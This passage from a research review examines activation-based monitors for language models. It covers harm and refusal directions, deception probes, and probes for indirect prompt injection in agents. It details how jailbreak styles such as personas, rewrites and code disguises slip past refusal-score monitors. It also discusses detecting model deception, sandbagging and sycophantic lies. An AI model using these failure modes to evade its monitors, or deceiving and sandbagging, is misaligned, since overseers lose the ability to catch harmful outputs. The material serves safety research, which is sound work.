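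The 11 directions of Joad and colleagues can also be consistent with this account. If each pair has a cosine of 0.5, each of the 11 can have a cosine of 0.71 with one shared direction. Moving the activations the same distance along any of them would then change the refusal score equally, and the parts that differ could affect the wording. Joad and colleagues found a similar pattern when they broke the activations down with a sparse autoencoder. A small core of features was active across all kinds of refusal, and many others were tied to one style or subject.

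Wollschläger and colleagues interpret their independent directions as separate mechanisms. That may be correct, but separate mechanisms could still feed into one final decision, as the five axes do in the example. For a monitor, it matters which of these directions real prompts affect. If different attacks lower different axes, a monitor that reads *r* detects all of them, while one that reads only the first axis misses most. Wollschläger and colleagues weakened one of the independent directions using only optimised text in the prompt, without editing activations.

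### Recognising harm and deciding to refuse

Most of these directions come from comparing harmful requests, which models usually refuse, with harmless ones, which they usually answer. This comparison can't show whether a direction represents harm or refusal. To distinguish the two, *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) studied harmful requests that a model answered and harmless ones that it refused.

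Zhao and colleagues read the activations at two tokens: the last token of the user's request and the last token of the whole prompt, which comes slightly later because chat software adds formatting tokens after the request. At the first token, the activations grouped by whether the request was harmful, so a harmful request that the model later answered was closer to other harmful requests. At the second, they grouped by whether the model was about to comply or refuse, so the same request was closer to the harmless ones that it answered. In Llama 2, the direction for harm at the first token and the direction for refusal at the second had a cosine similarity of only about 0.1.

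Pushing activations along either direction made the models refuse harmless requests, so a simple steering test couldn't distinguish them. Zhao and colleagues therefore added a question to each request, which the model had to answer with "Certainly" if the request could cause harm and "No" if it couldn't. A model that judged a request harmful would then answer "Certainly" rather than "No", which sounds like a refusal. On harmless requests, pushing along the harm direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while pushing along the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

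The result for the refusal direction is weak evidence by itself, because a push towards refusing would favour the word "No" regardless of how the model classified the request. The result for the harm direction is stronger evidence, because a direction that only triggered refusals shouldn't produce "Certainly".

*Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) reports a similar separation in a multilingual model. The model's harm direction was almost perpendicular to the change that accompanies refusal, with a cosine of at most 0.10 in any layer. The harm directions for different languages nearly coincided in the middle of the network, with average cosines of 0.90 to 0.95. However, the harm signal was weak. The two classes were never more than 0.95 standard deviations apart, which corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.75 if the scores are normally distributed.

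Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *HARC* that the harm and refusal directions in Llama-3.1-8B were closely aligned around layer 12 but nearly perpendicular at layer 27. A designer who fits both directions at layer 12 would therefore get two scores that measure nearly the same thing.

It is less clear whether harm directions or refusal directions vary more between topics. According to a post by the researchers behind *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, harm directions may differ between categories of risk, while refusal directions are more consistent. The near-identical harm probes of Shah and colleagues and the 11 refusal directions of Joad and colleagues suggest the reverse. These studies use different tokens, categories and fitting methods, and nobody seems to have compared the two kinds of direction with everything else held fixed.

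### Four requests and two scores

A monitor could use a harm score, a refusal score or both. In the simplest picture, each score is either high (1) or low (0), and there are four cases:

| Case | Example | Harm score | Refusal score | Harm minus refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign request, answered | How to bake a cake | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Harmful request, refused | How to make a bomb | 1 | 1 | 0 |
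| Successful jailbreak | The bomb request, in a disguise that works | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Over-refusal | How to kill a frozen computer process | 0 | 1 | −1 |

The refusal score is 0 for both the cake request and the disguised bomb request, because the model is about to answer both, so no threshold on this score can separate them. If the monitor flags high scores, it catches the two requests that the model is already refusing and misses the jailbreak. Flagging low scores instead would catch the jailbreak, but would also flag almost all ordinary traffic.

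Arditi and colleagues observed this overlap on a small Qwen model in 2024. They took 128 harmful requests and appended a string optimised to prevent refusal. The string reduced the activations' similarity to the refusal direction to about the level seen for harmless requests, whereas random strings of the same length left it high. They tested only one such string on one model.

The harm score does separate the jailbreak from the cake request. It also flags the harmful request that the model refused, which may be useful to a company looking for abusive users but is a false alarm for a system that only needs to stop harmful answers. Such a system could subtract the refusal score from the harm score, which leaves only the jailbreak with a score of 1. The difference is still a weighted sum, so it doesn't need a complicated classifier. But errors in either score affect the result, and if harm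 is clearest at the end of the request and refusal at the end of the prompt, the monitor has to read two activations.

High harm and low refusal can also occur together without an attack. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) attributes unsafe behaviour in languages with little training data to this kind of mismatch, where the activations encode harm but the model doesn't refuse.

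Zhao and colleagues built a monitor called Latent Guard that classifies a request by whether its activation is closer to those of known harmful requests or known harmless ones. On Qwen2, it correctly classified 75% of jailbreaks that used persuasion. Llama Guard 3, a separate safety model with 8 billion parameters, correctly classified 17.8%.

Not every jailbreak has a high harm score, though. Chua and colleagues measured both scores on successful attacks against Llama-3.1-8B, at layer 27, and found a different pattern for each of three methods:

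| Attack | Harm score on the prompt | Refusal score on the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| The prompt gives the model a persona | High | Low |
| Another model rewrites the request | Low | High |
| The request is disguised as code | Low | Low |

Only the persona attack matches the simple picture. Rewritten requests look like over-refusals on these two scores, but the model answered them, so a high refusal score doesn't guarantee a refusal. Requests disguised as code look nearly the same as benign ones. A monitor that reads only the prompt could miss both kinds of request, even if it measured the two directions perfectly.

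The harm signal returned once the model started to answer. Chua and colleagues averaged the activations over the first 32 tokens of each answer and scored them along directions fitted to answers. Persona attacks and rewritten requests scored about as high as other harmful answers. Code attacks scored lower but were still distinguishable from benign answers. Scoring the answer's activations can therefore catch attacks that the prompt scores miss, but only after the model has written part of the answer.

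### The harm direction in twelve small models

Llorente-Saguer's study is the broadest test of a harm score. It covers 12 models with 0.5 to 1.3 billion parameters, from four families (Qwen2.5, Qwen3.5, Llama-3.2 and Gemma-3). Each family is tested in three versions, which are a base model that has only learned to predict text, a version tuned to follow instructions, and a tuned version from which other developers have removed the refusal direction. The main monitor uses the highest value of each activation entry across the prompt's tokens.

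The smoothed-AUROC direction had a mean AUROC of 0.982 and caught 79.7% of harmful requests at a 1% false-positive rate. It also worked on datasets not used to fit it. On two other collections of harmful requests, its AUROC averaged over the models was between 0.961 and 0.979, including when the harmless prompts were chosen to look dangerous. A check for improbable text never exceeded an AUROC of 0.67 and caught less than 1% of harmful requests.

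Some separate safety models do better than the activation monitor. At a 1% false-positive rate on the same test data, WildGuard (7 billion parameters) caught 99.6% of harmful requests, Llama Guard 3 caught 93.2%, and ShieldGemma (9 billion parameters) caught only 30.4%, despite an AUROC of 0.939. The activation monitor adds about 4 milliseconds to the model's normal computation.

The AUROC barely changed in the models that no longer refuse, which supports Zhao and colleagues' claim that harm and refusal are separate. The catch rate at a 1% false-positive rate varied more. It fell from 83.4% to 71.8% in Qwen2.5 and rose from 85.7% to 89.4% in Llama-3.2, but the margins of error overlap in both cases. A harm score could therefore keep working after someone has tampered with a model's refusals. Zhao and colleagues also found that the harm signal stayed largely the same in models retrained to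 accept harmful instructions.

The same separation may partly explain the 73° gap between the direction fitted to the highest values across tokens and the one fitted to the last token, because Arditi and colleagues used the last-token method for refusal. Or the gap may arise only because the two methods summarise a prompt differently. Llorente-Saguer's measurements can't distinguish between these explanations.

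Most of the harm signal lay along a single direction when the activations were read by taking their highest values across tokens. Llorente-Saguer deleted that direction and fitted a new one to what remained, and the mean AUROC on the tuned models dropped to 0.598, not far above chance. When the last token was used instead, it dropped to 0.780, so more of the signal lay in other directions. Shah and colleagues, by contrast, found that replacement probes stayed accurate, but they tested those probes on data from the same sources as the training set.

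A direction can also go out of date when developers train the model further. Llorente-Saguer took the difference-of-means direction from each base model and used it on the tuned version, then compared it with a direction fitted to the tuned version itself:

| Family | Angle between base and tuned directions | AUROC, base direction | AUROC, own direction | TPR at 1% FPR, base direction | TPR at 1% FPR, own direction |
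|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 18° | 0.973 | 0.975 | 59.7% | 64.3% |
| Qwen3.5 | 17° | 0.988 | 0.987 | 81.5% | 82.1% |
| Llama-3.2 | 39° | 0.978 | 0.988 | 75.4% | 82.7% |
| Gemma-3 | 73° | 0.922 | 0.979 | 17.5% | 75.1% |

In three model families, the old direction still worked well. In Gemma-3, tuning rotated the harm direction by 73°, and the old one caught 17.5% of harmful requests instead of 75.1%. Someone looking only at the AUROC of 0.922 would have had little warning of this. A newly fitted direction recovered the information about harm, so tuning hadn't removed it, but the monitor was using the wrong direction. Llorente-Saguer doesn't know why Gemma-3 behaves differently.

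All of these tests used single English requests with no attempt to hide their purpose. The high detection rates therefore don't contradict the results of Chua and colleagues, and they may be weak evidence about detecting jailbreaks.

### What "the" direction can mean

Chance differences between samples probably explain little of the disagreement. Mohammad, in *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics*, used one method to fit harm directions to random splits of the data and found cosines above 0.97 between the directions. The 73° gaps appeared when Llorente-Saguer changed how the monitor reads the tokens or switched to a differently trained version of the model.

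Training has a particularly large effect on refusal. In *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) studied OLMo-3, a model whose developers publish versions from many stages of training. The refusal direction in the finished model had a cosine similarity of only 0.155 with the direction found using the same contrast in the base model. This is about twice the value expected for unrelated directions with similar statistics. The base model therefore contains a weak precursor, but later training creates most of the direction.

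The finished direction also accounts for very little of the variation in OLMo-3's activations, ranking in the lowest tenth. A designer who used PCA to keep only the largest sources of variation could easily discard it. Just before the answer, the activations of four models had between 8.6 and 14.7 effective dimensions, a count that gives more weight to directions with more variance. A direction that is decisive for refusal can add almost nothing to this count, so the count isn't a good guide to how many dimensions a monitor needs.

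Refusals may depend on different information in different models. Reblitz-Richardson swapped parts of the activations between matched requests and found that OLMo-3's refusals depended on a narrow harm signal, while Llama-3.1-8B's depended on broader moral content. The OLMo-3 experiment used only 42 pairs of requests, and the result for one Qwen model was unclear.

"The refusal direction" is short for a direction that separates two sets of prompts at a particular layer and token in a particular version of a model. One such direction is often enough to control whether a model refuses, and one harm direction can detect most openly harmful requests. But a direction for complying or refusing cannot identify a jailbreak by itself, because a jailbroken model complies, as it does with a harmless request. To detect harmful answers, a monitor needs a direction fitted to contrast harmful and harmless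 requests that the model answers. Its designer should refit the direction and recheck the catch rate whenever the model is retrained.

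## Is there one direction for deception, and does it carry over to new tasks?

Lies are harder to label than refusals because a lie can be impossible to tell from an honest mistake from the text alone. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) defines a lie as a statement the model believes to be false, and takes the model's belief to be whatever it consistently says when under no pressure to lie. Checking this for thousands of answers takes a lot of work, so researchers usually train a probe on deception that is easy to produce and hope that the probe's direction also detects other kinds.

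### Probes trained on instruction pairs

In early 2025, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained a deception probe on pairs of instructions, and later studies use this method as their baseline. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, describe the steps:

1. They take a simple factual statement, such as one about the size of blue whales, and insert it as the model's answer.
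2. They run the model on this answer twice. In one run, the system prompt (the instructions that come before a conversation) tells the model to pretend to be an honest person. In the other, it tells the model to pretend to be a deceptive one.
3. They record the activations at one layer for every token of the answer except the last five, and average them.
4. They train logistic regression to tell which system prompt the model had.

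The answer is the same in both runs, so any difference in its activations comes from the prompt. Step 3 drops the last tokens so that the remaining text, such as "The blue whale is the", could still become true or false. The difference in activations may then reflect whether the model intends to finish honestly, but it could also reflect that the model is playing a character or that the prompt contains the word "deceptive".

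Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues used Llama-3.3-70B for their 2025 probe. Natarajan and colleagues report that it had AUROCs above 0.96 on tests such as insider trading, where a model hides that it traded on inside information, and sandbagging, where it deliberately does badly on a test. However, the probe also flagged some completely honest answers, and probes of this kind often flag fiction and role-play. When Natarajan and colleagues used the same method on the much smaller Gemma-2-9B, the mean AUROC over ten deception datasets was 0.689, and the AUROC on sandbagging was 0.518, barely above chance.

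### Matching the probe to the kind of lie

Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes with different system prompts, factual statements, layers and choices of tokens to find out which of these affects performance most. The system prompts explained 70.6% of the variance in AUROC, the layer 2.7%, the statements 2.5% and the tokens 0.6%. On Llama-3.3-70B, the prompts explained 71.0%. These shares depend on which options the experiment included, and the Gemma probes came from only three layers, so layers could matter more over a wider range. Still, two designers could get very different deception probes because they worded one instruction differently.

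Natarajan and colleagues then had a language model write prompt pairs for 16 kinds of deception, including evasion, concealment and giving in to pressure. In the pair for pressure, one prompt asks for the truth even when it is inconvenient, and the other asks for the more convenient answer even if it is inaccurate. They compared three ways of choosing a probe:

| Probe | Mean AUROC over ten datasets | Test labels used to choose it |
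|---|---|---|
| Default honest and deceptive prompts | 0.689 | None |
| Best single probe for all datasets | 0.721 | 50 examples from each of three datasets, which then didn't count towards the score |
| Best matched probe for each dataset | 0.797 | All of them |

The 0.797 is an upper bound, because reaching it requires knowing in advance which probe will do best on each test. The largest single improvement also depends on knowing this. It came on the "known facts" part of MASK, a benchmark that pressures models to contradict what they believe. AUROC there rose from 0.374 with the default probe to 0.697 with the probe for giving in to pressure.

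An AUROC of 0.374 is worse than chance, so the default probe usually scored honest answers as more deceptive than lies. In one example, the system prompt told the model to act as a Boeing spokesperson and protect the company's reputation, and a customer asked whether Boeing knew about software problems before two crashes. The model answered truthfully. The default probe flagged the answer, but a probe trained on prompts about outright lying did not. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the default probe responds to answers that don't fit the role, and a spokesperson in this role would be expected to lie.

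Two further tests suggest that the benefit of matching isn't just luck. First, Natarajan and colleagues split each dataset in half, chose the best matched probe on one half and ranked the probes again on the other. The same probe came first 45% of the time, compared with about 6% by chance. Second, they made a new dataset for each kind of deception by telling the model either to deceive in that way or not to. The matched probe beat the default on 12 of the 16 datasets and ranked in the top three on eight, whereas a random ranking of the 16 probes would put it in the top three on about three. This test is closer to what a designer could do, since it only requires naming the kind of deception in advance. But the model was lying on instruction, as in the training data, so the test was probably easier than real use.

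Fewer than 16 directions can cover the 16 kinds of deception. The probes for evasion, exaggeration, false alarms, forgery, tricks and white lies gave similar scores, with an average correlation of 0.85. Only the probe for invented sources gave scores unlike those of any other probe. Natarajan and colleagues also trained probes on some examples from each of the ten test datasets. On nine of the datasets, these probes had AUROCs of at least 0.993 on the remaining examples. Each of those nine datasets therefore had a single direction that was enough to detect deception, but training on the instruction pairs didn't produce it.

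### From instructed lies to spontaneous ones

When a deployed model deceives its users, it usually does so without being told to. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (Luikham, 2026) compared this spontaneous deception with instructed deception in Llama-3.1-70B. In the instructed set, the system prompt told the model either to be honest or to deceive. In the spontaneous set, the scenario gave the model a reason to deceive but no instruction to, and a second language model judged whether it had deceived.

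The directions for spontaneous and instructed deception were related but far from identical. Their cosine similarity over the answer tokens was 0.52 for fabricating facts and 0.44 for omitting them, compared with 0.011 by chance. A probe trained on spontaneous deception had an AUROC of 0.999 on instructed deception. Probes trained on instructed deception had a best AUROC of 0.918 on spontaneous deception, compared with 0.981 for a probe trained on spontaneous deception. Luikham suggests that spontaneous deception leaves subtler traces, so a probe that can detect them can also detect the more obvious traces of instructed deception.

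The ability to distinguish kinds of deception transferred much worse. A probe trained to separate fabrication, omission and honesty made no mistakes on instructed answers. On spontaneous answers, it correctly labelled 99.5% of honest answers but only 16% of fabrications and 39% of omissions. This is a concern for matched probes, because they depend on differences between kinds of deception and learn those differences from instructions. The evidence comes from one model and from scenarios that another language model wrote.

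A change in how the examples are built can also hurt transfer. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* tests instruction-pair probes for Llama-3.1-8B on two datasets:

- In AI Liar, the context determines whether an answer is deceptive. A salesperson says that a T-shirt contains no cotton, and the system prompt says either that this is true or that it is false. The answer is the same both times.
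- In Roleplaying, the content of the answer determines it. A student who missed a deadline either admits to poor time management or invents a grandmother's surgery. The system prompt is the same both times.

The best AUROC was 0.992 on AI Liar but only 0.706 on Roleplaying, where the probe caught 7.8% of lies at a 1% false-positive rate. AI Liar resembles the training pairs more closely than Roleplaying does, because those pairs also have identical answers in different contexts.

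That explanation is plausible, but the comparison doesn't rule out others. AI Liar has only 54 examples, and the deceptive T-shirt prompt also promises the model a high reward for making the sale, so a probe could respond to the incentive rather than the lie. Model size may also matter, since the 2025 probe on Llama-3.3-70B had an AUROC of 0.964 on Roleplaying.

### A general direction that narrow training misses

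A probe may fail on a new kind of lie because no single direction works for both the old and new kinds, or because such a direction exists but the training data didn't reveal it. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) found evidence for the second explanation in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*. They trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B using true and false statements of five types, such as definitions, empirical facts and facts about fictional worlds. These probes transferred well across the five types but had AUROCs of about 0.55 on sycophantic lies, where the model abandons its own answer to agree with the user. A probe trained on all the kinds together, including sycophantic lies, did well on each of them.

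Ying and colleagues also found more than one general direction. They found one that worked across all the datasets, removed it from the activations, trained a new probe on what was left, and repeated the process until they had five perpendicular directions that each worked broadly. After removing these and some others shared by several types of truth, they could still find directions that worked for one type and were close to chance on the rest. "The deception direction" could therefore mean any of several directions, some much more general than others.

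The usual cosine between two probes is a poor guide to whether one will work on the other's data. Ying and colleagues compared it with a version that takes account of how much the activations vary:

cos_Σ(*w*₁, *w*₂) = *w*₁ᵀΣ*w*₂ / √(*w*₁ᵀΣ*w*₁ · *w*₂ᵀΣ*w*₂)

Here *w*₁ and *w*₂ are the weights of the two probes, and Σ is the covariance matrix of the test activations. Suppose *w*₁ = (1, 5) and *w*₂ = (1, −5). Their ordinary cosine is −0.92, so they point in nearly opposite directions. But suppose also that the two activation entries vary independently, with standard deviations of 1 and 0.01. The second entry then hardly affects either probe's score, so the corrected cosine is 0.995 and the two probes rank examples almost identically.

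Across all pairs of datasets, the corrected cosine explained 98% of the variation in AUROC, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. This is less surprising than it looks, because the corrected cosine is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. If the second probe was trained on that dataset and separates it almost perfectly, any probe whose scores agree with it will also do well. Training the second probe also requires labels from the new task, so the corrected cosine helps explain transfer but can't predict it for a kind of deception that nobody has labelled.

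The training that turns a base model into a chat model may make sycophantic lies harder to detect. Probes trained on other types of truth had an AUROC of 0.74 on sycophantic lies in the base versions of two Llama models. In the chat versions, the AUROC was 0.62 for the 70-billion-parameter model and 0.59 for the 8-billion-parameter one.

### Choosing the components that transfer

If a training set contains both general and misleading directions, a designer could try to discard the misleading ones before fitting the probe. Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, tested this on Llama-3.1-8B:

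1. They averaged the activations at layer 15 over each answer in Roleplaying. After they dropped ambiguous answers, 59 honest and 172 deceptive ones remained.
2. They gave every activation entry the same variance, applied PCA and kept the 100 components with the most variance.
3. They chose some of these components and discarded the rest.
4. They trained a logistic regression on the Roleplaying answers, using only the chosen components.
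5. They tested it on three other datasets. In the first, a model that has traded on inside information reports on the trade. In the second, it is asked to confirm that it didn't use such information. The third is sandbagging.

To see how well step 3 could work, Yoo and Skapars used labels from the target dataset to choose the components. Their search starts with no components. In each round, it tries adding each remaining component separately, retrains the probe on Roleplaying each time, and keeps the component that raises the target AUROC most. It stops when no component raises the AUROC by more than 0.001. They ran the search on four fifths of the target data and measured AUROC on the remaining fifth, repeating this until they had tested on every fifth. The search chose 15 components on average for insider-trading reports, 8 for confirmations and 14 for sandbagging.

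Yoo and Skapars also tried a method that needs no target labels. For each component, they gave a language model the eight highest-scoring and eight lowest-scoring Roleplaying examples. The language model described the difference and rated from 1 to 10 how useful the component would be for detecting deception elsewhere. The highest rating was 6, and they kept the 19 components that received it in both of two runs.

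| Components used | Data used to train the weights | AUROC, insider-trading reports | AUROC, sandbagging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full activation | Roleplaying | 0.706 | 0.606 |
| 19 chosen by a language model | Roleplaying | 0.881 | 0.662 |
| About 15 chosen with target labels | Roleplaying | 0.929 | 0.832 |
| All 100 | Target dataset | 0.936 | 0.869 |

On insider-trading reports, the language model's choice closed 78% of the gap between the full activation and the search, but on sandbagging it closed only 25%. On confirmations, the full activation already had an AUROC of 0.874, which left little room for improvement.

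### Why variance and probe weights choose badly

On insider-trading reports and sandbagging, keeping the components with the most variance worked much worse than the search. Role-playing answers probably differ more in topic and style than in honesty. For insider-trading reports, the search chose components ranked 89th, 93rd and 97th by variance, which keeping only the top 15 would have discarded.

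Probe weights don't reliably show which components will transfer, because they measure how much each component helps detect lies in the training data, where spurious features also help. In the earlier two-axis example, the topic axis would have received the larger weight. When Yoo and Skapars kept only the components that the Roleplaying probe weighted most heavily, the probe transferred about as poorly as it did with the full activation. For every target, the 15 components with the largest weights included at most one of those the search chose.

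Even the weights of a probe trained on the target data didn't identify the right components. On sandbagging, keeping the components with the largest weights gave an AUROC below chance. This may be because a component can separate lies from honest answers in both datasets but in opposite directions. For example, if liars in role-plays tend to deny things and sandbagging models tend to give long explanations, a component for denial would look useful on the target data, but a probe trained on Roleplaying would give it the wrong sign. The search avoids such components because it tests each one with the weights from Roleplaying.

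The high AUROCs from the search are weaker evidence of transfer than they seem, because choosing 15 components out of 100 for their effect on the target AUROC is itself a way of training on the target data. With the same target labels, a designer could train a probe directly and get a slightly better result. A good control would shuffle the Roleplaying labels and run the search again. If the AUROC stayed high, the result would come mostly from the target labels rather than anything general in the training data.

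The language model's choice is stronger evidence because it used no target data. The components it chose also did better than the same number chosen by variance. But it gave only 3 out of 10 to a component that the search had chosen for two targets. That component seemed to contrast medical leave with project updates. Yoo and Skapars used one model and one training dataset, and they didn't change the activations along the components to check what they do. A component described as "denial" might therefore represent something else that happened to accompany denials in sixteen examples.

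### Directions from role-play

Another way to choose a subspace is to have the model play honest and deceptive characters. Mahadik and Skapars (2026), in *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, gave Llama-3.2-3B eight deceptive roles, such as spin doctor, and seven honest ones, such as whistleblower. They averaged the activations for each role, applied PCA to the averages, and trained probes on other datasets using only the first three components. These probes transferred better between most pairs of deception datasets than probes on the full activation did, although some did worse on new examples from their own training dataset.

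This method didn't scale up well to Llama-3.3-70B. Al Zami and colleagues trained a probe on one dataset and tested it on five others. The mean AUROC was 0.639 with three role-play components, compared with 0.732 for the full activation. They had more success with a single direction, the difference between the average activations for deceptive and honest roles, which can be computed without labelled lies. Its mean AUROC was 0.916 after they added ten roles, including some that deny knowing things they know.

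The direction also beat an ordinary probe on Mistral-Small-24B and Gemma-3-27B, but it did worse on Qwen2.5-72B, scoring 0.453 against the probe's 0.559. Qwen often failed to stay in character, so Al Zami and colleagues changed the prompts until 69% of its answers were fully in role, the same share as for Llama. The direction still did worse than the probe.

Some of the high scores come from wording. In one dataset, the model denies knowing the answer to hazardous questions that it can answer. Most of the lies are denials and most of the honest answers are not, so checking whether an answer contains a denial gives an AUROC of 0.916. To remove this clue, Al Zami and colleagues compared only answers that said exactly "I do not know the answer." On 78 lies and 112 honest denials, the role-play directions had AUROCs of 0.71 to 0.72. About one random direction in 40 scores 0.733 or higher, so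 the role-play directions' scores could be due to chance.

To lie in this way, the model must know the answer and deny it, and the role-play directions mainly detect the denial. Al Zami and colleagues therefore built a second direction for knowledge. They took 60 questions that the model can answer and 60 that nobody can, and inserted the same denials after each set. The difference of means between the two sets had an AUROC of 0.793 on these identical answers. It also did better than random directions on Mistral, and narrowly on Qwen, but not on Gemma, where the comparison had only 34 lies. As with harm and refusal, the two directions gave information that neither gave alone, but adding their scores raised average transfer on Llama only from 0.916 to 0.922.

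### Does the number of dimensions depend on the model family?

Zolfaghari (2026), in *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses*, reports that effective rank, another count of effective dimensions, differs greatly between model families. Zolfaghari trained two versions of each of five models, one on correct answers and the other on plausible wrong ones, and measured the effective rank of the two versions' pooled activations. It was about 1.06 in some layers of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, but between 60 and 234 in every layer of the two Gemma-2 models.

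As with refusal, such a count doesn't show how many directions a monitor needs. A linear probe uses only one direction, yet it separated the two versions of Gemma perfectly from the second or third layer onwards.

The experiment also may not measure dishonesty. Zolfaghari trained two more versions of each model on random data unrelated to honesty, and a probe distinguished them with an AUROC of at least 0.99. The original probe may therefore partly detect which version of the model produced the activations. The cosines between the directions for the two contrasts were below 0.05, which suggests that the directions are mostly separate. But an ordinary cosine can be misleading when a few directions hold most of the variance, as they do in Llama and Qwen. When Zolfaghari rephrased the questions, the honesty probe's AUROC fell from almost 1 to between 0.52 and 0.59 in all five models, regardless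 of their effective rank.

### When narrowing helps a probe transfer

Using fewer dimensions helps a probe transfer when the labelled data mix a general direction with misleading ones and the designer has other information about which to keep. That information could come from a second kind of deception, a language model's descriptions or a role-play contrast. Reducing the number of dimensions isn't enough by itself. Transfer didn't improve when the probe used only the components with the most variance, or only the three role-play components on the 70-billion-parameter model.

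A more varied training set can give an ordinary probe much of the same benefit. Al Zami and colleagues also trained an ordinary probe on five datasets at once and tested it on the sixth. Its mean AUROC, excluding the dataset of denied knowledge, was 0.915, compared with 0.917 for the role-play direction. On eight datasets from a lie-detection competition, an ordinary instruction-pair probe did better than the role-play direction, with 0.784 against 0.705. The role-play direction's AUROC rose to 0.799 when they included the models' reasoning tokens.

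A designer with labelled examples of many kinds of lies should therefore start with an ordinary probe trained on all of them. Narrowing is more useful when only one kind has labels, but the designer still needs a small labelled set of another kind, not used to choose the directions, to check whether narrowing worked. The check should use the threshold planned for deployment. When Al Zami and colleagues allowed 1% of honest answers in each dataset to raise a false alarm, the best of their six detectors, the role-play direction on Llama, caught 47% of the lies.

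## Does the monitor read the decision or the situation?

A separating direction reflects everything that differs between the two sides of its contrast set, including differences the designer did not intend. The deception probes trained on instruction pairs had this problem. It is easier to study in AI agents under attack, where researchers can separately count how often an attack was present and how often it worked.

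Agents read emails, web pages and files that other people have written. In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in one of these so that the agent follows them instead of the user's request. For example, a user asks when the next yoga class is, and a calendar entry tells the agent to send an email first. Exposure means that the agent has read planted instructions, and commitment means that it will act on them. Commitment requires exposure, but an agent can read planted instructions and ignore them.

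### Two contrast sets from the same attacks

In *Exposure Is Not Commitment*, Sinha (2026) measured the decision and the situation separately on AgentDojo, a benchmark that simulates banking, an office workspace, Slack and travel booking. The main test ran each of 40 workspace tasks with each of six planted instructions, and once without an attack. Qwen2.5-7B then chose a tool call. A case counted as unsafe if the model called a tool listed as unsafe for that attack. This gave 141 unsafe cases, 99 that were attacked but safe, and 40 clean ones. Each case had three steps, with the tool call at the third, so a monitor could raise an alarm at most two steps early.

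Sinha first trained a nearest-centroid probe to separate the unsafe cases from all the others. The probe classifies each activation by which group's average it is closer to. It ranked every attacked-but-safe case above every clean one, so its AUROC for exposure to an attack was 1.000. But its AUROC for separating attacked cases that turned unsafe from those that stayed safe was only 0.629. Before the tool call, it raised an alarm in all 141 unsafe cases, but also in all 99 attacked-but-safe cases and 18 of the 40 clean ones.

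A single AUROC over all the cases hides this. The overall figure was 0.736, which is the average of the AUROCs against the two kinds of safe case, weighted by their numbers:

(99 × 0.629 + 40 × 1.000) / 139 = 0.736

Adding clean cases would therefore raise the overall AUROC without improving the probe. A monitor that detected exposure perfectly but guessed at random about commitment would have an AUROC of 0.64 on this test set, and 0.95 if nine in ten safe cases were clean.

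Sinha then trained probes only on the 240 attacked cases. Both classes contain planted instructions, so detecting exposure to them no longer helps a probe tell the classes apart. A logistic-regression probe had an AUROC of 0.853 using only the steps before the tool call.

The change of contrast set explains only part of the rise in AUROC from 0.629 to 0.853, because the type of probe and the steps included also changed. Leaving out the third step raised the original probe's AUROC from 0.629 to 0.672. Retraining the same type of probe on attacked cases raised it to 0.763, and switching to logistic regression raised it to 0.853. The switch to logistic regression contributed about as much as the change in training contrast, which Sinha calls the main bottleneck.

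Even the better probe isn't accurate enough to stop an agent by itself. With the threshold set to catch 90% of unsafe cases, it raised false alarms on 34% of the attacked-but-safe ones. Its AUROC also fell to 0.795 on user tasks that weren't in the training data.

Sinha repeated the experiment on two other models, with 480 attacked cases each:

| Model | Clean share of safe cases | Exposure, trained on unsafe versus rest | Commitment, trained on unsafe versus rest | Commitment, trained on attacked cases only |
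|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 29% | 1.000 | 0.672 | 0.853 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 13% | 0.957 | 0.785 | 0.912 |
| Mistral-7B | 11% | 0.282 | 0.835 | 0.896 |

The last column again uses logistic regression, and the two before it use nearest-centroid probes. On Mistral, the unsafe-versus-rest probe predicted commitment fairly well but usually scored clean cases as more dangerous than attacked-but-safe ones. Nearly all of Mistral's safe cases were attacked, so the contrast mostly reflected commitment, and the few clean cases had little influence on the direction. Across the three models, commitment scores rise as the share of clean cases falls. Three models are too few to establish a trend, but the same labelling rule produced directions with different meanings.

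This may explain why some earlier attempts to predict unsafe actions failed. Sinha cites a study by Fomin, David and LeVi in which a direction separated its contrast set perfectly but raised no alarm in hundreds of cases where the model then acted unsafely. Sinha didn't rerun that study's data, so this explanation is only a possibility.

An exposure monitor can still be useful if the response to an alarm is mild. Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States*, trained exposure probes on eight models with up to 2.8 trillion parameters. When a probe raised an alarm, their software inserted a short warning about injections at the start of the model's reasoning. On Qwen3-8B, this reduced the attack success rate from 47.2% to 2.9%, and the agent completed 69.1% of clean tasks. Inserting the warning at every step was about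 as effective against attacks, but the agent completed only 54.3% of clean tasks.

But the exposure score doesn't show whether the agent needs this help. Dong and colleagues also rewrote attacks until the agent obeyed them, and the exposure probe still detected them from Qwen3-8B's activations with an AUROC of 0.999.

### A text classifier predicts the decision equally well

Sinha also trained a text classifier called TF-IDF logistic regression on the same attacked cases. It counts words and word pairs, giving more weight to those that are rare in other texts, and has no access to the model's activations.

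| Model | Activation probe | Text classifier | Activation probe, new user tasks | Text classifier, new user tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.853 | 0.855 | 0.795 | 0.780 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.896 | 0.945 | 0.856 | 0.806 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.912 | 0.921 | 0.905 | 0.905 |

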